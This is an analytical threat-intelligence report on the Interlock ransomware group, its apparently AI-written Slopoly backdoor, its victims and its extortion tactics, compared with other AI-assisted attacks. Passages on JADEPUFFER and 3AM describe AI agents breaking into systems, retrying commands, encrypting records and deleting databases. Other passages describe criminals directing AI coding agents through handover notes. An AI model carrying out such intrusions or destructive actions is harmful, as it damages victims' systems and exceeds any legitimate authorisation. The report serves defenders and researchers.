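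The two known vendor IDs are 0 and 43 in decimal. Zero may be the default. The developers could have chosen any number, so 43 does not imply that there are 43 vendors. Vögele found no advertisements for Interlock affiliates or other signs of recruitment, which also favours a closed group, although a group could recruit privately.

The field is therefore compatible with a closed group that has outside suppliers. IBM does not report that copies with different IDs regularly led to different ransomware, or to separate teams that negotiated their own ransoms, either of which would count against that view.

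### Attribution when malware is disposable

Much of this analysis depends on criminals reusing code. A dependable backdoor used to take so much work to write that its owners kept it for years, and analysts could follow it from one attack to the next. IBM X-Force expects AI to produce "ephemeral malware" that is used once and then replaced, which analysts could not trace between attacks in this way.

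IBM connected Slopoly to Hive0163 because the script was on a server in an attack that also involved NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the Interlock encryptor. IBM reports no code that Slopoly shares with any of them. Like NodeSnake and InterlockRAT, Slopoly sends information about the computer in JSON, a common text format, but so does a lot of harmless software. If IBM had found the script alone on another company's server, its code would have given little reason to suspect Hive0163.

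This fits IBM's prediction, but it would also be true of a new backdoor that a person had written from scratch, because analysts always need something besides code to attribute the first sample of a new program. If Hive0163 uses Slopoly again, defenders can compare the new copy with the one IBM uploaded to VirusTotal, but if the group has an LLM write a different program for each attack, they will have to start again. Nobody has publicly reported a second Slopoly attack or a disposable program that replaced it, so the prediction remains untested for this group.

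If each attack had used a fresh backdoor, IBM might have missed the connections between Supper and InterlockRAT and between NodeSnake and ModeloRAT, which rest largely on code. Shared servers and access suppliers would still leave evidence, and so would the ransomware, since a criminal who wants to be paid has to tell the victim whom to contact. Defenders who stop an attack early would lose the most, because they may have only the disposable backdoor to examine.

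Whether groups will keep sharing crypters is harder to predict. They may, because keeping a crypter ahead of security products takes more skill than writing a simple script. But a readable script like Slopoly can run without a crypter. If less skilled criminals come to rely less on specialists, as IBM expects, and stop using private crypters, analysts will also lose the connections that shared crypters reveal.

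AI use can also leave new evidence that analysts can use without recognising anyone's programming style. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reports that affiliates of a growing number of ransomware brands use AI in their attacks, and some have left their working files exposed. Ahmed reports that the servers on which investigators found thousands of AI messages from INC and The Gentlemen affiliates also held 46 encryptor builds. The security company CloudSEK connected another exposed directory to an affiliate of Aurora ransomware. The directory held the operator's command history and an encryptor containing Aurora's ransom note, and four of the operator's victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

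The Rhysida affiliate with the Athena backdoor also left instructions for an AI coding agent. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes handover notes in Russian that listed, for each new AI session, the access the attackers already had and the actions that needed the operator's approval. Such notes can show how someone works even if the malware changes with every victim.

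They still may not show who that person is. According to ThreatRoundup, the security company Hunt.io had examined the same exposed directory and concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using a toolkit written by a Russian speaker. CloudSEK read the handover notes as the work of a Russian-speaking affiliate.

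## Victims and extortion

IBM has not named the organisation that Hive0163 attacked with Slopoly, and has published too little about the attack to match it to a known Interlock victim or to show whether the organisation ever appeared on the group's leak site. Public information about other victims comes from that site, from notices by governments and health-sector bodies, and from the victims' own statements. It matters who made each claim, because the group uses the leak site to frighten victims into paying, and victims have reputations and lawsuits to consider.

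### Counting the victims

Several organisations have counted Interlock's victims, but not all counted the same thing. IBM X-Force took its count from the group's leak site, and RansomLook, a website that tracks ransomware groups' posts, also uses that site. Comparitech, a technology-research website, separates attacks confirmed by the target from those claimed only by the criminals. ITPro's *Interlock ransomware gang is ramping up activity, CISA warns* gives Comparitech's 2025 figures, and Comparitech's *Cybercriminals say they hacked Winona County, MN (again)* (2026) gives those for 2026.

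| Period | Source | Count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to July 2025 | Health-ISAC | 51 | Attacks, 7 of them in the health sector |
| October 2024 to July 2025 | Comparitech, in ITPro | 33 | 16 confirmed attacks and 17 unconfirmed |
| 2025 | IBM X-Force | About 80 | Victims claimed on the leak site |
| 2026, up to the Winona County claim | Comparitech | 16 | Claimed attacks, 6 of them confirmed |
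| All posts up to 31 August 2026 | RansomLook | 123 | Leak-site posts |

The total has grown since August. SOCRadar's *Interlock Ransomware Group* lists six organisations that appeared on the leak site on 12 October 2026. If RansomLook recorded each of them once, its count would be at least 129.

The different periods explain much of the variation, but not why Health-ISAC counted 51 attacks in July 2025 when Comparitech counted only 33. Comparitech counts only attacks that someone has reported publicly or the criminals have claimed. Health-ISAC's members share warnings with one another, so it may have known of other attacks, but its profile does not explain how it reached 51. RansomLook counts posts, so it would count a victim twice if the group posted about it twice.

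A claim is not independently confirmed when two trackers copy it from the same leak site. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP Ransomware Data Leak Sites Report* (2025) repeats leak-site posts without checking them, and warns that criminals make mistakes and sometimes misname victims.

An unconfirmed claim may still be true. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* notes that many reports arrive months, and sometimes years, after the attack. Victims had confirmed 48% of the attacks in Comparitech's July 2025 count, but only 38% of those in its 2026 count. The lower share is consistent with some recent victims not having disclosed their attacks yet.

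The leak site also omits some victims. Organisations that pay quickly may never appear there, because the threat to publish works only if paying keeps their data off the site. Comparitech cites a Sophos survey in which nearly half of companies paid to get their data back. Nobody outside the group knows what proportion of Interlock's victims paid, but if half did and the group listed only the others, the 80 victims listed in 2025 would represent 160 attacks.

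Interlock seems to have listed victims more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. RansomLook recorded 123 posts in total and IBM counted 80 for 2025, which leaves 43 for late 2024 and the first eight months of 2026 together. Even if all 43 were from 2026, that would be about five a month, compared with nearly seven a month in 2025. The group may have attacked fewer organisations, or more victims may have paid.

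### Sectors and regions

Education had the most Interlock attacks in Health-ISAC's figures for 2025 and 2026, and health was among the top four sectors. Health-ISAC says Interlock has also hit manufacturing, legal services, government and construction notably often. SOCRadar ranks education, manufacturing and health care highest.

SOCRadar describes twelve of the most recent victims, listed from June to October 2026. Four are manufacturers, three provide health care and two are educational institutions. This mix differs slightly from that of earlier victims, but twelve organisations are too few to show that education is no longer the most common sector.

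Most of the victims Interlock claimed in 2025 were in the United States, according to IBM X-Force. SOCRadar also names Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Australia and Mexico. ITPro's examples include the American kidney-care provider DaVita and West Lothian Council in Scotland.

The FBI concluded that Interlock chooses victims by opportunity, according to a July 2025 advisory it published with CISA, the US health department and an information-sharing centre for state and local governments. If so, education's lead doesn't mean that the group set out to attack schools. A fake update on a hacked website catches people who happen to visit, and universities have many thousands of users. Schools may also be overrepresented on the leak site if they pay less often than companies do.

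The group's attacks are opportunistic but not random. The traffic distribution system that supplies Interlock sorts visitors before showing them a fake page, and the group can decide which of its infected networks to pursue. Sophos' *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation*, from August 2026, describes a current focus on critical infrastructure, health care and education in North America and Europe. Victim counts cannot show whether the group prefers these sectors or just gets into them more easily.

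### St. Paul, Minnesota

The best-documented Interlock case began on 25 July 2025, three days after the federal advisory. Security software in St. Paul, Minnesota, detected suspicious activity by privileged accounts on a backup server. Ransomware groups have reason to look for backups because victims without them have fewer alternatives to paying.

The City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), a presentation to state legislators, describes the attack day by day. The city disabled the accounts and isolated the affected servers, but found a day later that the attackers still had a way in. It hired an incident-response company and cut off most employees' remote access. On 28 July the attackers tried to encrypt virtual servers, and the city shut down its whole network. This matches CISA's advisory, which reported that Interlock had at that point encrypted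 only virtual machines.

St. Paul contained the attack by shutting down its network, but the shutdown also caused much of the disruption. The city closed its online payment system and some library and recreation systems, and its buildings lost Wi-Fi, according to MPR News' *Minnesota National Guard assists city of St. Paul after cyberattack* (2025). Emergency calls still got through, although police and fire vehicles needed a backup connection to the dispatch system. Departments worked by hand and paid employees on time.

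The governor sent the Minnesota National Guard, whose cyber team stayed for 17 days. More than 3,000 employees reset their passwords, most of them in person at an auditorium where staff also scanned their devices. Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) reports that the city had restored 75% of its systems by 22 October, almost three months after the attack. Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026) reports that officials put the cost of the immediate response at $2.5 million, not counting longer-term security improvements.

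#### What the attackers took

Interlock listed St. Paul on its leak site on 11 August and claimed to have stolen 43 gigabytes of data, a figure the city confirmed. The files came from a network drive that parks and recreation employees used, and amounted to about 0.03% of the 153 terabytes on the city's servers. Mayor Melvin Carter said they could include anything from copies of identity documents to recipes, according to MPR News' *Hackers post some St. Paul files online after city refuses to pay* (2025).

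The stolen files were a small share of the data, but they held personal information on 12,484 people, according to City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2 July 2026). The information included Social Security numbers, and the people affected included employees and participants in parks activities. The Record's *Ransomware gang claims attack on St. Paul city government* had reported in August 2025 that residents' data was in a separate cloud application and was unaffected. That may have been true of the application, but the city evidently kept some residents' information elsewhere too.

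The city told legislators that its backups had prevented the attackers from holding its systems hostage. This is convincing, because it had clean copies from the day it detected the intrusion. It also credited the backups with limiting the theft, which is less convincing, because backups do not stop attackers from stealing files. Early detection and the network shutdown are better explanations for the limited theft.

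St. Paul already had several of the defences that CISA recommends. It required a second proof of identity for remote access, monitored its computers for suspicious activity, trained staff to recognise deceptive messages and kept offline backups. These measures did not keep Interlock out, but they helped the city recover without paying a ransom. Officials have not said how the attackers got in.

### Kettering Health

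Kettering Health, a 14-hospital system in Ohio, took its computers offline on 20 May 2025 after discovering an attack. The outage disrupted much of its inpatient care, and its electronic health records were unavailable for just over two weeks, according to HealthExec's *Interlock claims responsibility for Kettering cyberattack, stolen data listed for sale*. Kettering resumed normal operations by mid-June.

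Interlock later claimed to have stolen 941 gigabytes of data in 732,490 files. Kettering told SecurityWeek that it had "reason to believe" Interlock was responsible. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kettering Health says data breached in ransomware attack*, Kettering confirmed in a July notice that someone had viewed or taken files between 9 April and 20 May. The intruders had access for up to six weeks before Kettering discovered them. The files may have contained diagnoses, treatments, Social Security numbers and bank details. Kettering's notice supports Interlock's claim that it stole data, but the 941-gigabyte figure comes from Interlock.

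The number of people affected by the Kettering Health attack became public about a year after the breach. In March 2026, the US health department's breach portal still listed 500, which The HIPAA Journal identified as a placeholder. The portal now lists 1,695,382, according to Paubox's *Kettering Health ransomware hit 1.7M, confirmed year after Interlock breach*.

Like Kettering, Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center has revised the number of people it notified. Comparitech reports that the center, another of Interlock's largest victims, has raised its figure to more than 1.6 million.

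Patients have filed 44 lawsuits over delayed or denied care at Kettering. The suits are allegations, and a court may find that some of the delays did no harm. But they show that a ransomware attack on a hospital can have consequences beyond the ransom demand and the stolen files.

### Two attacks in 2026

Winona County, Minnesota, took its systems offline in April 2026 after detecting ransomware. Interlock later claimed to have stolen more than 2 million files and posted images of what it said were county documents. The county confirmed the attack and said the attackers had released information from its network. But it did not acknowledge Interlock's claim, and Comparitech could not verify it.

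The county had suffered another ransomware attack in January. It was still improving its network when the second attack came, and said the improvements helped it detect the intrusion. Its preliminary investigation suggested that different criminals were behind the two attacks, so the January attack should not count as one of Interlock's.

AngMar Management Services, a Texas company that manages home health care and hospices, discovered an intrusion on 20 July 2026. BlackFog, a security company, reports that the attack exposed the personal and medical records, including diagnoses and prescriptions, of 126,196 people. Interlock claimed responsibility for the attack, and SOCRadar reports that AngMar appeared on Interlock's leak site on 11 August.

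### How the group applies pressure

Interlock steals a victim's data before delivering the ransom note. CISA reported that the operators distribute the note through Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators change settings on many computers at once. The note contains a code unique to the victim and the address of a private negotiation page on Tor, but no ransom amount. The group asks for payment in Bitcoin after the victim makes contact.

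Withholding the ransom amount forces the victim to contact the group first. It probably also lets the group set its demand after looking through the stolen files and seeing how worried the victim is.

The notes put pressure on executives as well as technical staff. In *READ_THIS_ONE_FIRST.txt*, a note archived online by Ransomware.live, the criminals threaten to publish the data unless the victim contacts them within 72 hours. They blame the attack on the victim's weak security and warn that ignoring them could mean breaking major laws. In another note from the archive, *FIRST_READ_ME.txt*, they address the organisation's leadership directly and accuse it of neglecting security. Arete's *Ransomware Trends & Data Insights* (2025) quotes a similar statement from the group's leak site: "We don’t just want payment; we want accountability."

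The legal threat has some substance, because organisations that lose personal data may have to notify people and may face lawsuits. But Minnesota law required St. Paul to notify the people whose information was stolen, and paying the thieves for a promise to delete the files would not have removed that duty. A victim also has no way to check that the criminals have deleted every copy.

CISA found that Interlock had carried out its threats to publish stolen data. St. Paul's files appeared online 17 days after the city detected the attack. The Record noted that the city's entry on the leak site showed no price or deadline.

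Carter thought the group considered the files of little value, noting that it had given them away without trying to sell them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack*. HealthExec's report that Kettering's stolen data was for sale gives his view some support. But a group that threatens to publish data has a reason to do so even when the files are worthless, because future victims will not fear a threat it never carries out.

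The group's published files can be hard to reach. RansomLook lists 180 file servers for Interlock, besides the leak site's pages. Over the 30 days before RansomLook's late-summer count, the leak site's main page was reachable 97% of the time, but the average for all the group's listed addresses was 11%. The downtime offers victims little protection, since others may have copied their files while a server was working.

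### Demands and payments

Little is publicly known about how much Interlock demands. St. Paul has not disclosed the demand it received, and Comparitech did not know what the group wanted from Winona County or whether the county paid.

When St. Paul asked the attackers to show what they had, they ended the conversation, according to Carter. He took this as a sign that they had little of value, but they may equally have concluded that the city was stalling and would not pay. Carter said the city refused to pay partly because it was unlikely to be locked out of its data, and partly because the FBI and the National Guard advised against it.

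On 23 May 2025, Kettering's administrators said they had not paid the attackers or been in direct contact with them, Journal-News reported. That statement covers only the first three days of the attack. SecurityWeek also thought Kettering had not paid, in an article written after the group added Kettering to its leak site.

These two refusals are weak evidence of how often victims pay. An organisation that refuses is likely to appear on the leak site and have to answer questions, while one that pays has a strong reason to keep quiet.

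St. Paul would have had to spend part of the $2.5 million even if it had paid the ransom. A decryption key only unlocks files, so a victim that pays still has to find out how the intruders got in, remove their access and replace stolen passwords.

### Investigations and disruption

The FBI had been investigating Interlock before the St. Paul attack, and the July 2025 advisory drew on its findings up to June. The FBI then led the criminal investigation in St. Paul. The city gave technical signs of the attack to Minnesota's state technology agency, and officials shared them across the state so other organisations could watch for the same intruders.

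The investigation was still active in late August 2025, when the city declined to discuss publicly who was responsible. The city's July 2026 report mentions cooperation with law enforcement but no arrests. That does not rule out sealed charges or action by authorities elsewhere.

In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted Fox Tempest, a service that sold certificates. The disruption could have affected Interlock only if the group had bought certificates from the service, and IBM could not establish whether it had. Health-ISAC still listed Interlock as active in August 2026, and the group was adding victims to its leak site in October.

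## How Slopoly compares with other AI-assisted malware

When IBM X-Force announced Slopoly, it wrote that AI use by high-profile criminals signals "the start of a fundamental shift" in the threats organisations face. Slopoly alone is weak evidence for that claim. If an LLM did write the script, an established ransomware group has used AI-written malware at least once, but one case doesn't establish how many other groups do the same or whether their number is growing. Other investigators have published evidence on those questions since early 2025, and some of it supports IBM's claim better than Slopoly does.

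### IBM's two-stage forecast

IBM X-Force argues that LLMs have made software, including malware, much cheaper to write. It expects this to increase the amount of malware before it improves the quality, and it dismisses the "doom and gloom" of early predictions about AI. It still warns defenders not to relax, because attackers use whatever works and, as Slopoly illustrates, often don't need anything sophisticated.

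IBM describes AI-written malware as the first stage of an arms race and expects models to make decisions during attacks in the next. An AI agent could run an intrusion, using a model to choose each step, carry it out and read the result before choosing another. Malware could also query a model from the victim's computer and change its behavior there in response.

The stages overlap. Four months before IBM announced Slopoly, Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to alter and hide themselves. IBM described such cases as isolated examples, made either by well-resourced attackers or as demonstrations. It expects criminal groups to catch up at different speeds, depending on which models they can get. It thinks some will pay for commercial services or use stolen access keys, but most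 will rely on free models or run their own.

Much of this is plausible, but Slopoly isn't enough to confirm it. Its code doesn't show how long it took to write, and Hive0163 already had better backdoors. If AI is fundamentally changing ransomware, data from many attacks should show more attackers, faster attacks or greater damage.

### How much AI malware reaches companies

Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made the most direct attempt at a count in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Its researchers collected 405 files connected with AI, searched for each one in records from customers' computers, and found 12 of them (3%). A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis found roughly 15 to 20.

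All 12 files set off alerts, and Unit 42 says the company's products blocked every sample sent to a customer. Most of the remaining files were research demonstrations, samples that companies use to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name. Some of the demonstration ransomware gave a payment address from which nobody could collect the money.

The count is good evidence that AI malware was not reaching Palo Alto's customers in large numbers in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2026. The records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025 and end before IBM found Slopoly. Unit 42 gives no dates for the 405 files, and any that appeared after June 2025 would automatically count among the unseen 97%.

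Unit 42's search would probably have missed Slopoly whatever period it covered, because Unit 42 looked for exact files by their hashes. IBM thinks a builder may give each Slopoly script different settings, which would also change its hash. The hash IBM published belongs to the redacted copy it uploaded to VirusTotal, so searching for it would not find even the original script on the victim's server. Hash searches work well for malware that criminals reuse, but badly for the disposable malware that IBM expects from AI.

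#### What the 12 files were

Unit 42 included any file in which AI played a part in the malware, its delivery or its branding. For example, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency qualified if its file name contained "ChatGPT". This broad definition makes both the total of 405 and the figure of 12 hard to interpret.

Eight of the 12 are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think an LLM partly wrote. (Unit 42's text gives seven, but its list has eight, which fits the total of 12.) One of the others is a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Another qualified only because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait.

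A third example is a fake Dropbox installer that delivers Oyster, a backdoor that IBM calls Broomstick and tentatively connects with Hive0163. Unit 42 uses the installer to illustrate how attackers write delivery code with AI, but gives no evidence that they used AI for this file.

The 12 files, all detected, are also a small sample. Software that missed one such file in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Eight of the files are versions of one program, so it may be fairer to count the five malware families. Software that missed one family in five would catch all five about a third of the time.

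In January 2025, FunkSec boasted that hardly any antivirus product recognised the latest version of its ransomware. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) confirmed that only three of VirusTotal's antivirus engines had flagged the file when it was uploaded, but the same file is on Unit 42's list of detected samples.

Palo Alto's software may have detected the malware by its behaviour when most signatures failed. But Unit 42 does not date the alert, so the alert may have come after Check Point published the file's hash on 10 January, when any security company could use the hash to block the file.

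#### Higher figures

Other reports from 2026 give a very different impression. In August, Kaspersky's experts reported that LLMs were generating "substantial portions" of malicious software, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). In October, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

Neither figure necessarily contradicts Unit 42's 3%, which is a share of known files, not of attacks. A ransomware attack can also involve AI without AI-written malware, for instance if the criminals used a chatbot to improve a phishing email.

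### What incident responders observed and inferred

As support, IBM X-Force cites the "similar observations of AI use during ransomware engagements" in Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The report covers more than 750 major incidents that Unit 42 handled in 2025.

The closest match to Slopoly is a set of scripts that responders recovered in a single ransomware investigation. The attackers had used them to spread their programs, move through the network and weaken security software across hundreds of systems. The scripts had unusually thorough comments, variants built from templates, and alternatives for steps that failed. Palo Alto Networks calls these features "consistent with AI-assisted development", which is more cautious than IBM's wording about Slopoly. But both companies rely on the same kind of evidence, so both could be wrong if thorough comments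 are a poor sign of an LLM author.

The report describes other uses of AI, with evidence of varying quality:

- **An insider.** Forensic analysis showed that an employee had used the company's own AI assistant to research internal systems, write a script for disrupting them and fix its errors. This is the firmest case, because investigators could examine how the employee had used the assistant.
- **A negotiation.** One extortionist's replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and speed. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that stock templates could produce the same pattern.
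- **A threat video.** An unskilled criminal had stolen data but had no plan for demanding money. He or she got one from an LLM, then recorded the threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the text from a screen.

These cases show that criminals use AI in several parts of their work, but not how often, because Palo Alto Networks does not say how many of the 750 incidents showed signs of AI. The company also acknowledges that it cannot see much of the activity, which takes place on attackers' own computers.

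#### The fourfold speed-up

The evidence for a wider change is that attacks have become faster. The fastest quarter of intrusions went from break-in to data theft within 285 minutes in 2024 and within 72 minutes in 2025. Palo Alto Networks announced these findings in *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), with "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in the headline. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* went further, attributing the drop from five hours to 72 minutes to AI.

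The responders measured the times but not what caused the speed-up. Intruders who log in with stolen credentials can start looking for data sooner, with or without AI, and the figure would also change if a different mix of companies called Unit 42 for help. Palo Alto Networks connects the speed-up with AI by citing an AI-assisted attack that its own researchers simulated, which reached data theft in 25 minutes. The simulation is evidence that AI can make an attack fast, but not that AI sped up the attacks Unit 42 responded to.

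The speed-up also looks smaller in the report's other figures. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 285 minutes in 2024 and within 72 minutes in 2025, which is the fourfold change in the headline. But the share of all intrusions that reached data theft in under an hour rose only from 19% to 22%, and the median intrusion in 2025 still took two days.

Palo Alto Networks concluded in February 2026 that criminals had moved "from experimentation to routine operational use" of AI. Six months later, Unit 42 described AI malware as overwhelmingly demonstrations, tests and research. Both statements could be true if criminals mostly use AI for short scripts, emails and negotiations, which would rarely appear in a collection of malware samples. Neither publication includes the numbers needed to check this.

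In its reading of the February report, IBM X-Force agrees that AI-written malware is not a technically new or sophisticated threat and that its main effect is to save attackers time.

### Slopoly among other cases

Individual cases are better than the surveys for seeing what AI did in an attack. The table puts Slopoly beside five others.

| Case | AI's apparent role | Who ran the attack | Main evidence of AI use |
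|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, January 2025 | Helped write ransomware | Inexperienced criminals | Comments in far better English than the group's own, and its statements |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Wrote code on the infected computer | Nobody, as it was a research prototype | Requests to a model inside the program, and its creators' confirmation |
| Slopoly, early 2026 | Wrote a backdoor script | An established ransomware group | Style of the code |
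| Network survey script, June 2026 | Wrote the script | An unidentified intruder | Style of the code and a leftover placeholder |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Ran the intrusion | An AI agent that someone had set up | Comments, fast corrections and a response to planted text |
| 3AM, September 2026 | Wrote and retried commands | A person working with AI | Timing and mistakes |

#### AI as the author

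Researchers had attributed ransomware-related malware to AI before IBM found Slopoly. The ransomware group FunkSec appeared in late 2024, more than a year earlier. Check Point Research noticed that the group's published scripts had detailed comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. It found similar comments in the group's ransomware source code. IBM had no such comparison for Slopoly because it has not published anything else by the script's author.

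FunkSec's operators also said that AI had helped with their ransomware, and they released a chatbot for malicious use. But their statements are not very reliable. They claimed ties to defunct hacktivist groups, probably to gain credibility, and some of the data they leaked came from other people's earlier leaks.

Unit 42 adds that the group compiled seven builds in six days, a pace it thinks suggests an LLM. This is weaker evidence than the comments, because programmers routinely compile a program many times in one day, and new builds may contain only small changes.

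The group claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, the most of any ransomware group that month and more than Interlock claimed in all of 2025. Check Point Research doubts that the real number was nearly that high. It judged the ransomware's author to be inexperienced and found that the code repeated work needlessly, calling one central function from five different places. It also reported ransom demands as low as $10,000.

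AI seems to have helped FunkSec's operators look like a major ransomware group, whereas Hive0163 was already one when it used Slopoly. Slopoly adds a capable user to the known cases of AI-assisted malware, which is why IBM stresses that the adopters are high-profile criminals.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes the closest parallel to Slopoly, a PowerShell script that Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. An intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran the script to list a company's users, computers and groups. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggests several failed attempts. It also had too many fallback methods, colourful screen output and a placeholder instead of a real server name.

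The placeholder is a useful clue that an LLM wrote the script, because an LLM has to make up a server name when the prompt doesn't include one, and a careless user may leave it in. Someone who copied the script from a tutorial could make the same mistake. As in the Slopoly attack, the intruder used a plain AI-written script for one job and legitimate tools for others, in this case to copy the data out.

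#### AI as the operator

Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* distinguishes three kinds of attack: those in which a model writes the malware, those in which human engineers build it with AI's help, and those that AI operates. IBM's evidence does not show which of the first two descriptions fits Slopoly, and nothing suggests that AI operated it. PromptLock, JADEPUFFER and the 3AM attack come closer to the next stage IBM describes.

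The security company ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program sent built-in, plain-language requests to an openly available model and ran the code the model returned. ESET said at the time that it had not seen PromptLock in attacks. Two days later, ESET learned that the program was a university prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

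AI's role here is certain, since the requests are in the program and its creators came forward. But the prototype did only part of a ransomware group's job. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Ransomware 3.0* that the program was already running on the victim's machine. They did not have it gain greater control of the computer, evade security software, spread to other machines or negotiate a ransom. Hive0163 has tools for most of these tasks.

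**JADEPUFFER.** Four months after IBM's forecast, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the cloud-security company Sysdig considers the first extortion attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent broke into one server through a known flaw, moved to a company's production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found and fixed the problem within 31 seconds.

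Like IBM, Clark relies partly on comments that explain each step, but also has evidence of how the attacker behaved. The agent's corrections matched the cause of each failure. It also acted on ordinary text planted on the target that a scanner would not have understood. This is strong evidence that an LLM was reading the results and choosing what to do.

It is less clear how much a person contributed. The agent had an administrator's login for the database server, but Sysdig does not know where the login came from and could not see the agent's instructions. The Next Web (2026) reported that no human was directing the keyboard, though a human could still have chosen the target. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment".

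The agent also never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. Interlock's operators, by contrast, keep the key they offer to sell. The payment address in the agent's ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation. Clark could not determine whether the model had repeated it from its training data or the operator controlled it.

JADEPUFFER supports two parts of IBM's forecast. An AI agent made the decisions in a real attack, and it searched for access keys to commercial AI services, among other things. IBM had expected criminals to steal such keys. The security company Expel accepted that the case mattered but titled its response *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

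**3AM.** The September 2026 attack on a group of British schools achieved more of a ransomware group's usual aims. An affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware-as-a-service operation, spent at least nine days in the schools' systems. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*, reports that the attacker stole about 40 financial files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them.

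Bitdefender investigated and inferred AI's role mostly from timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The commands also contained mistakes about the schools' backup software that are typical of a model working from memory.

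A person who had prepared several versions of a command could also send a complete rewrite quickly. The mistakes make that less likely, but the evidence that a model wrote the commands is stronger than the evidence that a model ran them. Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer and acknowledges that someone may have been copying text to and from a chatbot.

Bitdefender also thinks AI was suited to linking the schools' separate networks, which let the attacker move between them, but it labels this an interpretation. If Bitdefender is right, AI contributed more to this attack than Slopoly is known to have contributed to Hive0163's.

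IBM could not look for a similar pattern in the Slopoly case because it recovered none of the commands. Even if it had, the malware's 50-second wait between collecting commands would have blurred the difference between a quick retry and a slower one.

These cases make IBM's broader claim more credible than Slopoly alone does. Criminals of very different ability have used AI, and in two attacks in 2026 a model chose or wrote commands during the intrusion. But the cases do not establish that AI has made ransomware more common or more damaging. Investigators publish the cases they find remarkable, so a growing list of AI attacks may partly reflect growing interest in them.

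### Whether defence has to change

IBM X-Force and Unit 42 differ little on what customers should do now about AI-written malware. X-Force says AI is forcing defenders to "fundamentally rethink today's security paradigms", but its practical advice is more familiar and prioritises detecting malware by its behaviour. Unit 42 says behaviour-based detection already catches AI-written malware, since AI affects how someone writes a program and not how the program runs.

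Some of the apparent disagreement comes from IBM addressing two audiences. Its call for a rethink is strongest for threat-intelligence analysts, who may find disposable malware harder to attribute. It is weaker for companies that only want to block a backdoor, since they don't need to know who wrote it.

Both companies also sell security services, and each reached a conclusion that suits its products. IBM X-Force ends its account of Slopoly by offering a free trial of its threat intelligence, which is worth more to customers who think the threat is changing. Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto products that detected the samples.

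IBM's and Unit 42's less convenient findings are therefore easier to trust. IBM called Slopoly, its own discovery, mediocre, and Unit 42 reported that most AI malware never reached a customer. Unit 42's perfect detection record deserves more caution because the company was testing its own products.

#### Machines without protection

Behaviour-based detection should work on much AI-written malware because a backdoor has to contact its operators and ransomware has to alter many files, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. SC Media draws the same conclusion from the Huntress case, in which a signature for a one-off script would have been useless.

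Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn hackers are using AI chatbots to write malware*, asks how defenders would spot an attack if they could no longer recognise it by its behaviour either. Attackers who use a company's own administration tools already come close to that. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 incidents, more than four in five serious attacks involved such tools, and the 3AM attacker relied on them for almost everything except the encryption. This problem is older than LLMs. Defenders can still watch for rare events, and Baciu notes that a new link between two networks is one they can monitor with little effort.

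A bigger weakness is that detection software only works on machines where it is installed. The 3AM attacker worked from a machine that the schools did not manage, and tried to remove security software from other machines before encrypting them. Bitdefender advises putting protection on every machine, according to Coker. Preventable gaps helped the attackers in more than 90% of Palo Alto Networks' incidents. Some companies had fully protected one part of the business and left another exposed.

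Unit 42's record of catching every sample covers only computers that had its software. Slopoly stayed on a server for more than a week, but IBM does not say what protection that server had or whether anyone missed an alert. The case therefore doesn't show whether existing defences work against AI-written malware.

#### Attacks that outpace people

The better argument for rethinking defence is that AI may make attacks faster, but Unit 42's managers differ on it. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a set of interviews from later in 2026, Andy Piazza says AI-assisted attacks don't yet justify redesigning a company's defences. He adds that if attacks become faster or more numerous, companies that rely on detecting and responding to alerts may struggle, so they should put more effort into prevention. Richard Emerson expects autonomous attacks eventually to outpace human defenders, and says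 companies will have to use AI to defend against them.

Palo Alto Networks already recommends letting AI agents investigate alerts and then isolate computers or cancel logins without waiting for a person. That would be a considerable change for many companies, even though the underlying detection methods would stay the same. An agent that misreads an alert could also cut off a hospital's servers when nobody has attacked them.

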